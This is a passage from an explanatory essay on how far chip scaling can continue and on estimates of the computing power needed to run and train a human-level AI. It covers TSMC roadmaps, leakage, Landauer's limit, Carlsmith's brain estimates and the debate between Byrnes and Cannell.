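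The third change, **stacked transistors**, is still in the laboratory. Digital logic pairs n-type transistors, which conduct when their gate voltage is high, with p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. One of each makes an inverter, a circuit that turns a 1 into a 0. Today the two sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other, which in the ideal case halves the area of the pair without making either transistor smaller. In June 2026 Samsung presented stacked transistors with gates 42 nm apart and three sheets in each, and Intel showed working stacked inverters at 45 nm, according to the VLSI Symposium. Those gate pitches are only slightly smaller than the 48 nm of today's 2 nm class, so stacking would raise density after the pitch has nearly stopped falling. TSMC has no stacked process on its roadmap through 2029.

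At the same conference, imec described transistors whose channels are layers of molybdenum disulphide or tungsten diselenide, which still conduct well when only a few atoms thick. These transistors had contact pitches down to 50 nm, so for now they are no smaller than silicon ones.

TSMC doesn't plan to use the newest printing machines, called High-NA EUV, for any of these processes. These machines focus extreme ultraviolet light more sharply than current ones, and Intel will use them for 14A. Zhang said that TSMC kept finding ways to scale without them and called them "very, very expensive". The sharpness of the light therefore doesn't limit TSMC through 2029.

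### 2.3 times in three years, or in eleven months

Suppose a data centre has one gigawatt for the logic in its chips and replaces N3P chips with A12 chips in 2029. If the claimed 2.3-fold improvement from N3P to A12 holds, the data centre can perform 2.3 times as many operations with the same power. Over the three years until then, that is an improvement of about 32% a year (1.32³ ≈ 2.3).

By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, that quarterly total grows by a factor of 2.3 in eleven months and nearly 16 in three years. One recent year of growth exceeds the combined gain TSMC promises from three process improvements (N3P to the 2 nm family, then to A14, and the move to backside power).

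One of the two numbers measures operations per joule, though, while the other measures the total capacity of the chips people buy. Total capacity also rises when factories make more chips, buyers spend more, and designers find gains in numerical precision and architecture. The comparison shows that the current growth can't be coming mainly from smaller transistors, and that an end to shrinking would leave most of its causes in place. Those causes may not last, because buyers cannot keep increasing their spending several-fold every few years. If growth slowed, a steady 32% a year would matter more.

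Efficiency still matters when power is limited. If an operator can't get more than one gigawatt, chips with 2.3 times the efficiency would let it do as much computing as the old chips would with 2.3 gigawatts. The real benefit would be smaller, because the saving applies only to the logic. If logic used 70% of a package's power, a plausible share chosen for illustration, the package would need 0.3 + 0.7/2.3 ≈ 0.60 of its former power for the same work, making it about 1.65 times as efficient.

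The longer record is consistent with this. According to SemiWiki, TSMC claims 1.8 times the speed at the same power, or 4.2 times the energy efficiency, from the 7 nm process of 2018 to A14 in 2028. It claims about 30% less power at each of the four steps. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* describes the pace as "slowly but surely", and the efficiency gain works out at 15% a year.

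TSMC plans much larger gains from packaging. TSMC (2026) says that by 2028 it will produce a package with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM. SemiWiki reports that TSMC projects compute transistors per package could increase up to 48-fold between 2024 and 2029, and memory bandwidth 34-fold. Adding silicon therefore improves a package far more than shrinking its transistors does, but heat also limits it much sooner.

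### Leakage, tunnelling and heat

For decades, smaller transistors ran at lower voltages. This reduced the energy each one used enough that a square millimetre of chip gave off about the same heat even when it held more of them. This stopped in the mid-2000s because of **leakage**.

A transistor that is off is never completely off. The gate raises an energy barrier between source and drain, but heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get over it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, even a perfect transistor of the ordinary kind needs about 60 millivolts of gate voltage for every tenfold reduction in current:

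S = (kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 mV

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. None of these depends on the transistor's size. IBM measured about 70 millivolts in the experimental nanosheet transistors it presented in June 2026, so little room for improvement remains.

This explains why voltages have stayed near 0.7 volts. Lowering both the supply voltage and the threshold at which the transistor turns on by 70 millivolts would cut switching energy by 19%, because (0.63/0.70)² = 0.81, but leakage would grow tenfold. Lowering only the supply voltage avoids the extra leakage but makes the transistor slower.

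**Tunnelling** sets a harder limit on size. An electron behaves partly as a wave, and the wave extends a short way into barriers that the electron lacks the energy to cross. If the barrier is thin enough, the electron sometimes appears on the other side. The probability is roughly

P ∝ e^(−2κd)

where d is the barrier's thickness and κ depends on its height and on the electron's mass. For a free electron facing a barrier one electronvolt high, 2κ is about 10 per nanometre, so making the barrier 0.1 nm thinner lets nearly three times as many electrons through. The insulation under the gate reached this limit first. Chipmakers responded with different materials, which could be physically thicker and still give the gate the same control. Between source and drain, tunnelling becomes serious at gate lengths of a few nanometres. Gates in current processes are still 12 to 20 nm long, so ordinary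 leakage and the loss of gate control are the nearer obstacles.

**SRAM** shows how shrinking can stall well before it reaches such a limit. Each memory cell stores its bit in two inverters that reinforce each other's state, and it works only if its transistors match closely. In very small transistors, a few misplaced atoms or a slightly rough edge can noticeably upset that match, and a chip with billions of cells has to work even with its worst ones. The area of TSMC's densest cell has been about 0.021 square micrometres since 2020. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that a paper TSMC will present in December gives a cell area under 0.017 square micrometres for A14. 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) puts the reduction at over 19%, after a pause of about eight years.

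The smaller cell will help a chip keep more data close to its arithmetic units, but it will not replace HBM. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which would fill about 33,000 square millimetres at 48 megabits per square millimetre. That is 39 dies of the largest size a lithography machine can print, with no room on them for logic. At the 2 nm density of 37.4 megabits per square millimetre, the model would need 50 dies.

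**Heat** per square millimetre can fall or rise from N2 to A14, depending on how designers use the efficiency gain. A14 fits about 1.2 times as many transistors into an area, and each uses 25–30% less power at the same speed, so this heat falls to between 0.84 and 0.90 of its N2 level. If designers use the gain to run the chip faster instead, each transistor uses as much power as before and the heat rises by about 20%. That increase is manageable for a single die.

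Suppose the 48-fold increase in transistors per package by 2029 comes with the full efficiency gain from the 5 nm family to A14, which is three successive 30% cuts in power, or about 2.9-fold. If all those transistors switched as often as today's do, the package would draw about 16 times as much power. To limit power, part of the increase would have to be used to run more silicon at lower speeds. Stacking logic on logic makes cooling harder still, because heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones.

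### Landauer's limit

Behind these engineering limits there is one from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Before erasure a memory can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. Its entropy, a measure of how many states are possible, falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and at temperature T that means heat of kT ln 2. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is

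1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit multiplication and addition, without sparsity. A circuit for this operation needs roughly 500 logic gates. If each gate erased one bit, Landauer's minimum would be 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the H100 uses about 500,000 times that.

Ordinary chips cannot close most of this gap. The first reason is thermal noise, which can flip a bit by accident with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors, each switching a billion times a second, performs about 3 × 10²⁷ switches a year. To limit accidental flips to one a year, E has to be about 63 kT, or about 90 times Landauer's minimum.

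Wires are the bigger problem. One micrometre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads, whatever the size of the transistors it connects. Charging and discharging it at 0.7 volts takes CV² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which is 34,000 times kT ln 2. If each of the 500 gates drove one micrometre of wire in every operation, the wires alone would use 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The H100's total energy use per operation is only 14 times that.

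These inputs are rough, and the result isn't a fixed limit. Halving the voltage would cut the energy used in the wires to a quarter, though the chip would run more slowly. Denser transistors also help by shortening the wires between them. The calculation shows why Landauer's principle is a poor guide to the next few nodes, because the energy goes into moving charge along metal and almost none goes into erasing bits. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory use less energy than Landauer's limit, but it exists only as small laboratory circuits.

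### Dates for the end of shrinking

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives the most explicit forecast of a plateau. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a model of 32-bit speed to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, then extended the historical trends in process size and number of cores until each reached a limit.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu drew the limit on process size at random from a distribution based on published estimates of the smallest possible transistor, which ranged from about 0.7 to 3 nm. They assumed that designers would keep simplifying cores until each had roughly 600,000 transistors, about as few as the simplest cores in the data. They repeated the calculation a thousand times with different limits and trend lines. In the typical run, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. Speed is forecast to level off between 2027 and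 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 1.5 to 15 times the speed of an H100, which already reaches 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on this measure.

The first limit is the weak one, because "process size" in the data is only the node's label. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defended using it by showing that the label and the smallest dimension of a transistor had fallen together in the past, but admitted they had very few data points for GPUs with fin transistors. The model in effect applies a limit on real lengths to a label. TSMC's labels will enter the middle of the model's range with A14, while gates will still be about 45 nm apart. Imec's roadmap runs to a "0.3 nm" node in 2038, less than half the size that the model treats as the smallest possible.

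The forecast also leaves out tensor cores, three-dimensional designs and any new kind of computer, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It errs in the other direction by assuming that transistors would keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years, which they haven't. So the date of 2030 may turn out about right, but the reasoning gives little support for it. The industry's own roadmap, the IRDS, which the paper also cites, is a better source. The roadmap's 2022 edition projected that the basic dimensions of chips would stop shrinking around 2028.

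### Room in physics and room in practice

Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on AI hardware, argued in a 2021 essay cited by Epoch AI that shrinking could continue much further. Physical and manufacturing constraints, in Veedrac's view, still allowed transistor density to increase 20- to 100-fold, though the higher figure depended on whether manufacturers could stack layers of circuits without losing much to wiring and power. Stated limits tend to concern one dimension of one kind of transistor, but density also depends on how tightly designers can pack transistors together. If shrinking did end, companies could still make chips more cheaply and buy more of them. As an example, Veedrac described a system of 100,000 processors, each the size of a whole wafer, and estimated that it would need about as much power as the largest solar farms at the time produced.

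Four years later, Veedrac reviewed these claims, with mixed results. The argument about money held up best, since spending on AI chips had grown enormously. Transistor density was below its earlier trend, with the densest chips on sale only about 35% denser than before. Veedrac admitted underestimating how serious the stall in SRAM would become and expecting too much from new kinds of memory, most of which had since disappeared from view. The 100-fold figure depends on stacking circuits in three dimensions, which was still too speculative to judge.

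The IRDS had also moved its projection for a metal half-pitch of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033, with 7 nm following in 2034. The roadmap explains that better design, backside power and advanced packaging have made tighter wiring less urgent. Veedrac thought the delay could mean either that shrinking has reached its limit or that manufacturers keep finding cheaper ways to improve. TSMC's decision not to use High-NA machines in production until at least 2030 favours the second reading, since these better machines already exist. But TSMC would presumably buy them if it expected a large return from tighter wiring.

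The physical room left for shrinking matters little to a forecast if chipmakers can't use it quickly. A14 will arrive about two and a half years after N2 with 1.2 times the density. At that pace, a 20-fold increase in density would take about 40 years, compared with nine at the old pace of a doubling every two years. Stacked transistors could speed up progress for a generation or two, so 40 years is too pessimistic a prediction, but chips would still reach Veedrac's limits long after any date at which people now expect human-level AI.

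Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the efficiency of brains and computers, raised a different objection to the essay. He argued that GPU designers are short of power rather than transistors, and that extra transistors are useless if the chip lacks the power to switch them on. Veedrac replied that GPUs run well past their most efficient speed, so a designer with more transistors can run them all more slowly and get more work from the same power. TSMC's figures for A14 support Veedrac's argument for a single die. At the same speed, the power needed for an N2 die would run 1.33 to 1.43 times as many A14 transistors, but only 1.2 times as many fit. Cannell's argument is stronger for a package with ten compute dies.

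Cannell also gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would perform a hundred times as many. For the tenfold case, he expected a factor of only about 2 from the manufacturing process and about 5 from better low-precision matrix circuits.

By late 2025 efficiency had risen about 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, according to an estimate that Veedrac obtained from Anthropic's Claude. Nvidia's specifications are consistent with this, since 8-bit operations per joule rose 2.6- to 3.2-fold from the A100 (2020) to the B200 (2024). Another four years at that rate would bring the total gain to about eightfold in 2028, just short of Cannell's tenfold. The outcome depends on what counts as an operation. Comparing the B200's 4-bit operations with the A100's 8-bit ones doubles the gain to about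 sixfold already, and tenfold by 2028 then looks likely.

His split between process and design has also held up. The A100 and the B200 are one process family apart. At TSMC's usual 30% saving, that accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and design accounts for the other factor of 2. If Nvidia's 2028 chips have moved on two more generations, to the 2 nm family, the process will contribute another factor of 2 and bring the 8-bit total to about 6. The remaining factor of 1.7 would have to come from design, without A14.

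## How much computing would it take to run a human-level AI?

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. If its work amounts to a certain number of operations per second, a computer with that speed should be enough for human-level AI, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to find that number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required.

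Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might use fewer. His estimate is for a single brain, so it applies to the first two tests of human-level AI, doing paid remote work and replacing the best researchers. It doesn't apply to the third, because no single brain outperforms experts at virtually everything.

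### Synapses, spikes and operations

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one cell to the next at junctions called synapses. A synapse's strength determines how much an arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. Carlsmith's main approach, the mechanistic method, estimates how much computing it would take to model these events in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

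The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving per second

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons average 10 or even 100 spikes per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

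In the simplest model, each arriving spike takes 1 FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Real synapses sometimes fail to pass a spike on, and their effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover such details, which puts the total between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The operations can be low-precision. One study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

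A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened, so the cost catches up. It depends heavily on the model:

| Model of a neuron | Cost for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
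| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 FLOP per millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ion currents | 120 FLOP per 0.1 millisecond | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to copy one detailed cell | 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond | 10²¹ |

Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than enough and uses it as his upper figure. Learning, which changes the strengths of synapses, adds perhaps another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slowly spreading chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, to add little, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. His overall range stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

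The last row of the table is the best evidence that this range is too low. Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers of 128 channels each, but one layer of 128 units was enough when they removed the effects of a single type of receptor from the simulation. Running a seven-layer network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. But Beniaguev and colleagues thought a much smaller network might be enough, and predicting something can take far more computation than the thing itself usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict even though it can't perform a supercomputer's tasks.

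How little researchers know about neurons casts more doubt on all these figures than any one experiment does. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle is a lack of knowledge about which details of the neurons matter, not a lack of computing power. Researchers know even less about which details matter in a human brain.

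### Estimates from the retina, heat and communication

Carlsmith checked the result against three other methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up from there. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ calculations per second to match the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He multiplied that by about 100,000 to cover the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

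The retina is a convenient choice because researchers can control the light entering it and record the signals leaving it through about a million nerve fibres. But it may not be typical of the brain, and Moravec may have underestimated what it does. Recent deep networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, or at least 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million output cells, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives these networks little weight because their designers wanted accurate predictions and did not need to limit computation. In 2019, Eric Drexler instead compared systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation with the brain's capacity for similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough.

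The limit method uses Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most that many FLOP/s. The true number is probably far lower. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, expects the method to overestimate greatly because a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to move one bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its spikes (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

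The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information internally. The research group AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages per second between connected points. A small sample of computers had about 10¹² FLOP/s for every 1.7 billion such messages per second. At that ratio, a computer that matched the brain's communication would have roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these figures. The ratio also depends on how the computers were designed, so basing it on machines with twice the arithmetic units and the same wiring would double the estimate for the brain.

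### Why emulations need so much more

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published much higher figures in 2008 for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software so faithfully that it behaves like the original. In Carlsmith's summary, their estimates start at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons. A network of individual spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸, a model of the brain's chemistry 10²⁵, and a simulation of single molecules 10⁴³. Most participants in a workshop on the subject expected an emulation to need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

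Part of the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ comes from whether the calculation updates every synapse at fixed intervals or only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond performs 10¹⁸ updates a second, even if almost no spikes arrive. Carlsmith counts only the arriving spikes, at most 10¹⁵ a second.

Copying a brain without understanding it takes more computing because the copy has to include every detail that might matter, while an engineer who understands what the brain computes can leave most of them out. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, illustrates the difference with old video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation of it struggled to run one on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a thousand times the clock speed. Imperfect imitations had been running the same games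 on 25-megahertz PCs since the 1990s.

Human-level AI only has to match human abilities, so estimates of the computing needed to emulate a brain are relevant only if nobody finds a more direct way to build it.

### One H100 against one brain

Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes on a 4 nm-class process, is close to the brain in speed and nowhere near it in storage:

| | Human brain | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
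| Operations per second | about 10¹⁵ (range 10¹³ to 10¹⁷) | 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits, or 8 × 10¹⁴ at 40% utilisation |
| Storage | 10¹⁴ synapses, or 60 to 100 terabytes | 0.08 terabytes |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip from 2022 can do arithmetic about fast enough to match one brain. The storage figure for the brain assumes 5 to 8 bits per synapse. At 8 bits, storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s.

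In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell reached the same conclusion about an earlier generation of chips. He estimated that a single 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. An operator would need about 1,000 GPUs to hold the network and could then run about 1,000 copies of it.

The extra copies need almost no more hardware because they share the stored synapse strengths. At 40% utilisation, 1,250 H100s deliver about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and one copy uses only a thousandth of that. Each time a chip fetches a synapse's strength from memory, it can use it for all thousand copies, as it does when a language model serves many users at once. With a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, an H100 can read its whole 80 gigabytes about 42 times a second, or once every 24 milliseconds. That is only slightly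 coarser than the 10-millisecond steps in the least compute-intensive neuron model above.

The thousand copies are instances of one mind and share its synapses. They can work on different tasks, but if each were to learn from experience by changing its own synapses, as people do, each would need its own 100 terabytes. Adding GPUs can make the copies faster, because spreading a network over ten times as many chips leaves each chip with a tenth as much to read, though communication delays between the chips would eventually limit the gain. Cannell's argument that more GPUs would produce more copies rather than faster ones is therefore too strong as a general rule.

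### Does a mind need 100 terabytes?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argued that the true memory requirement is thousands of times smaller. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022, could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate assumes that researchers have spent about three years making such an AI efficient after learning how to build it.

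Byrnes bases his estimate of the arithmetic required on Carlsmith's numbers. He prefers the lower count of 10¹⁴ synapses and 1 FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He believes the real requirement could be about 100 times lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip without imitating neurons. He admits he has no justification for the factor of 100. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so it roughly meets even the higher figure.

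He estimates memory from how much a person knows. He thinks at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of thing that a language model stores, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about celebrities and insects. He judges that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits, so the whole cortex would hold about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to about 10 gigabytes. The card could read that much from memory 100 times a second.

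If so, the brain uses a thousand synapses to store each bit, which sounds wasteful. Byrnes offers two explanations. The visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas software can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. More generally, a synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so a fact the brain uses in a thousand different calculations may take a thousand synapses to store.

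Cannell objected that a system that stores its knowledge more compactly may need more arithmetic to use it. He also found it implausible that language models store 100 times as much as people, who are more capable. In reply, Byrnes compared the language model GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex that does similar work. He estimated that this part of the cortex uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP for a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, while GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ to process one token and learn from it. GPT-3, the more compact system, therefore seems to need less arithmetic. But his figure for GPT-3 is too low. At 6 FLOP for each of its 175 billion parameters, the model needs about 10¹², which reduces its advantage from a factor of ten to a factor of three. Equating a thought with a token is also very loose.

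A reader raised a stronger objection by pointing to people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, along with material such as phone books that is harder to compress. In June 2024, Byrnes called his 10-gigabyte limit for storing a person's knowledge "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with 100. He kept his overall conclusion, but 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090 or the 80 on a single H100. A requirement close to the new limit would therefore take two H100s rather than one gaming PC.

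That would still be about 600 times fewer chips than a literal count of synapses implies, and today's language models are evidence for the lower figure. Kimi K2.6 holds a much wider range of facts than any person, yet it fits in the memory of seven H100s. Byrnes's confidence in his estimates as a whole is harder to share. He says that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than 3,000 times his upper limit, even though their test was easier than his.

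### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

Cannell's argument about energy seems to better support the idea that human-level AI has to wait for smaller transistors. If the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, a machine that matched it would have to be near those limits too. Cannell writes that such AI would be feasible "only near the end of Moore's Law", the long trend of doubling the number of transistors on a chip.

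Cannell bases his case on the energy needed to handle each bit. Landauer's minimum at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts, but at that energy heat can easily flip the bit. Cannell estimates that a reliable bit needs up to 1 electronvolt, and that a signal uses that much again for every nanometre of wire it crosses. By this rule, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt. Synapses perform analogue multiplications, each of which needs about 100,000 charged particles to reach 8-bit precision despite the noise. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* independently supports part of this, reporting that human axons may already be at or close to their physical limit in size.

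*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) challenges each step. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, and has to lose only Landauer's minimum. It also doesn't have to multiply with analogue signals. A digital 8-bit multiplication could use as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analysis. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

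Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which do lose the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should have been clearer. The narrower claim is more useful for forecasting, because chips that recover their energy are not close to being sold. But it depends on what engineers can build, which is hard to predict. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, one reader pointed out that ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data 100 metres through copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is at most 5 femtojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's rule gives 10 to 100.

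Even if Cannell is right about the brain, data centres don't have to match its efficiency. The brain had to run on the food its owner could find, whereas an AI company can buy electricity. Another reader compared brains to birds, which fly very efficiently for each calorie, though aircraft outperform them by burning far more fuel. Cannell's own figures support this argument. He estimated that 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 copies would use about a megawatt, or a kilowatt per copy, and remarked that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. He thought that the GPUs of the day were already roughly powerful enough and that the obstacle was knowledge of the right algorithms. Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, the A100, came from the 7 nm family. Cannell's theory, which ties human-level AI most closely to the end of shrinking, therefore doesn't require a process below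 2 nm, because he believed that chips had nearly reached that end already.

### How many copies, and at what price?

One copy of a human-level AI would be a scientific event but would do only one person's work. Its economic effect, and its effect on AI research, would depend on how many copies could run at once:

copies = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation / FLOP/s per copy

A million H100s at 40% utilisation provide 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 8 bits. The chips alone draw 0.7 gigawatts. At a price of $34,000 spread over four years and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip costs about $1.04 an hour, which gives:

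| FLOP/s per copy | Copies on a million H100s | Cost of one copy per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 80 million | about 1 cent |
| 10¹⁵ | 800,000 | $1.30 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8,000 | $130 |
| 10²¹ | fewer than one | $1.3 million |

These costs exclude buildings, networks, cooling and idle time, and they apply only if memory is not the limit. Each copy could work about 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as long as a full-time employee.

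If human-level AI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a developer could run many copies on the machines it already owns. The 100,000 Blackwell chips that Huang says trained Astra could run about 200,000. If it needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a copy would cost more than most office workers, and companies would use it only for their most valuable work. Human-level AI might then exist for years before it became common, and its spread would depend on how quickly computing became cheaper.

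Today's systems also show that developers may not limit a human-level AI to "one brain's worth" of computing. A language model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second uses only 10¹³ FLOP/s, at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Developers get better results by having the model do more work on each task. A 1,000-token answer needs only half a second of computing on one H100. A reasoning model of the same size, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, might use 100,000 tokens and need 50 seconds. If a team of 50 agents works on a large project and each processes 10 million tokens, the project takes 10²⁰ FLOP, or nearly three days on one H100. That is 500,000 times as much computing as the 1,000-token answer, with a model of the same size. These task sizes are illustrative, and the chips would usually take longer because of the memory bottleneck.

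Developers can use more chips to make a system more capable as well as to run more copies of it. A model that falls slightly short of human level when it answers quickly may reach that level if inference is cheap enough for it to check its work, try several approaches or divide the job among agents.

### What would a smaller process change?

The 2.3-fold gain in energy efficiency that TSMC promises by 2029 would make a whole package about 1.65 times as efficient if logic uses 70% of its power. A site with a fixed power supply could then run 1.65 million copies instead of a million. That gain would be useful to the operator but tiny compared with the uncertainty about how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000, and 1.65 covers about a twentieth of it on a logarithmic scale. Unless the requirement happened to fall just beyond what existing chips can provide,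 a process improvement of this size could not determine whether human-level AI is possible.

Better energy efficiency would have even less effect on the price of a copy. Electricity accounts for 7 cents of an H100's hourly cost of $1.04, so a 30% cut in power would save about 2%. The cost of the chips matters far more, but a smaller process lowers it only if transistors become cheaper, which rising wafer prices may prevent.

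The memory requirement hardly depends on the logic process. If a mind does need 100 terabytes, the number of chips depends on how much HBM each one has. It would take 1,250 H100s to hold that much, but only 360 GB300 chips, or five racks, even though both chips are made on processes from the same 5 nm family. Larger memory stacks, and more of them in each package, have already reduced the number of chips by a factor of 3.5.

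The main exception is a robot that has to carry its own computer. To perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on the brain's 20 watts, a chip would need to do 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The H100 does about 3 × 10¹² at its peak 8-bit speed, which is 17 times too few. A 2.3-fold improvement would still leave a large gap. Nvidia's tiny 5 nm test chip reached 9.6 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers, which suggests that lower precision and slower, more efficient circuits could close more of the gap than the next few process generations. A robot with a good radio link could avoid the problem by running most of its computation in a data centre.

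## How much computing would it take to train a human-level AI?

Researchers can estimate the computing needed to run a human-level AI by counting an adult brain's neurons, synapses and spikes. An estimate for training has to account for how the brain acquired its abilities. A person learns some of them between birth and adulthood, but the brain that does the learning evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Nobody knows how much of that history a developer would have to repeat. Training would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which developers passed years ago, if one lifetime of learning is enough, and about 10⁴¹ FLOP if it has to repeat all of evolution.

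Those figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart, whereas Carlsmith's range for running a brain covers four. The uncertainty is larger because training compute is the compute needed to process each unit of experience multiplied by the amount of experience the model needs. The first depends on the model's size and the second on how efficiently it learns.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

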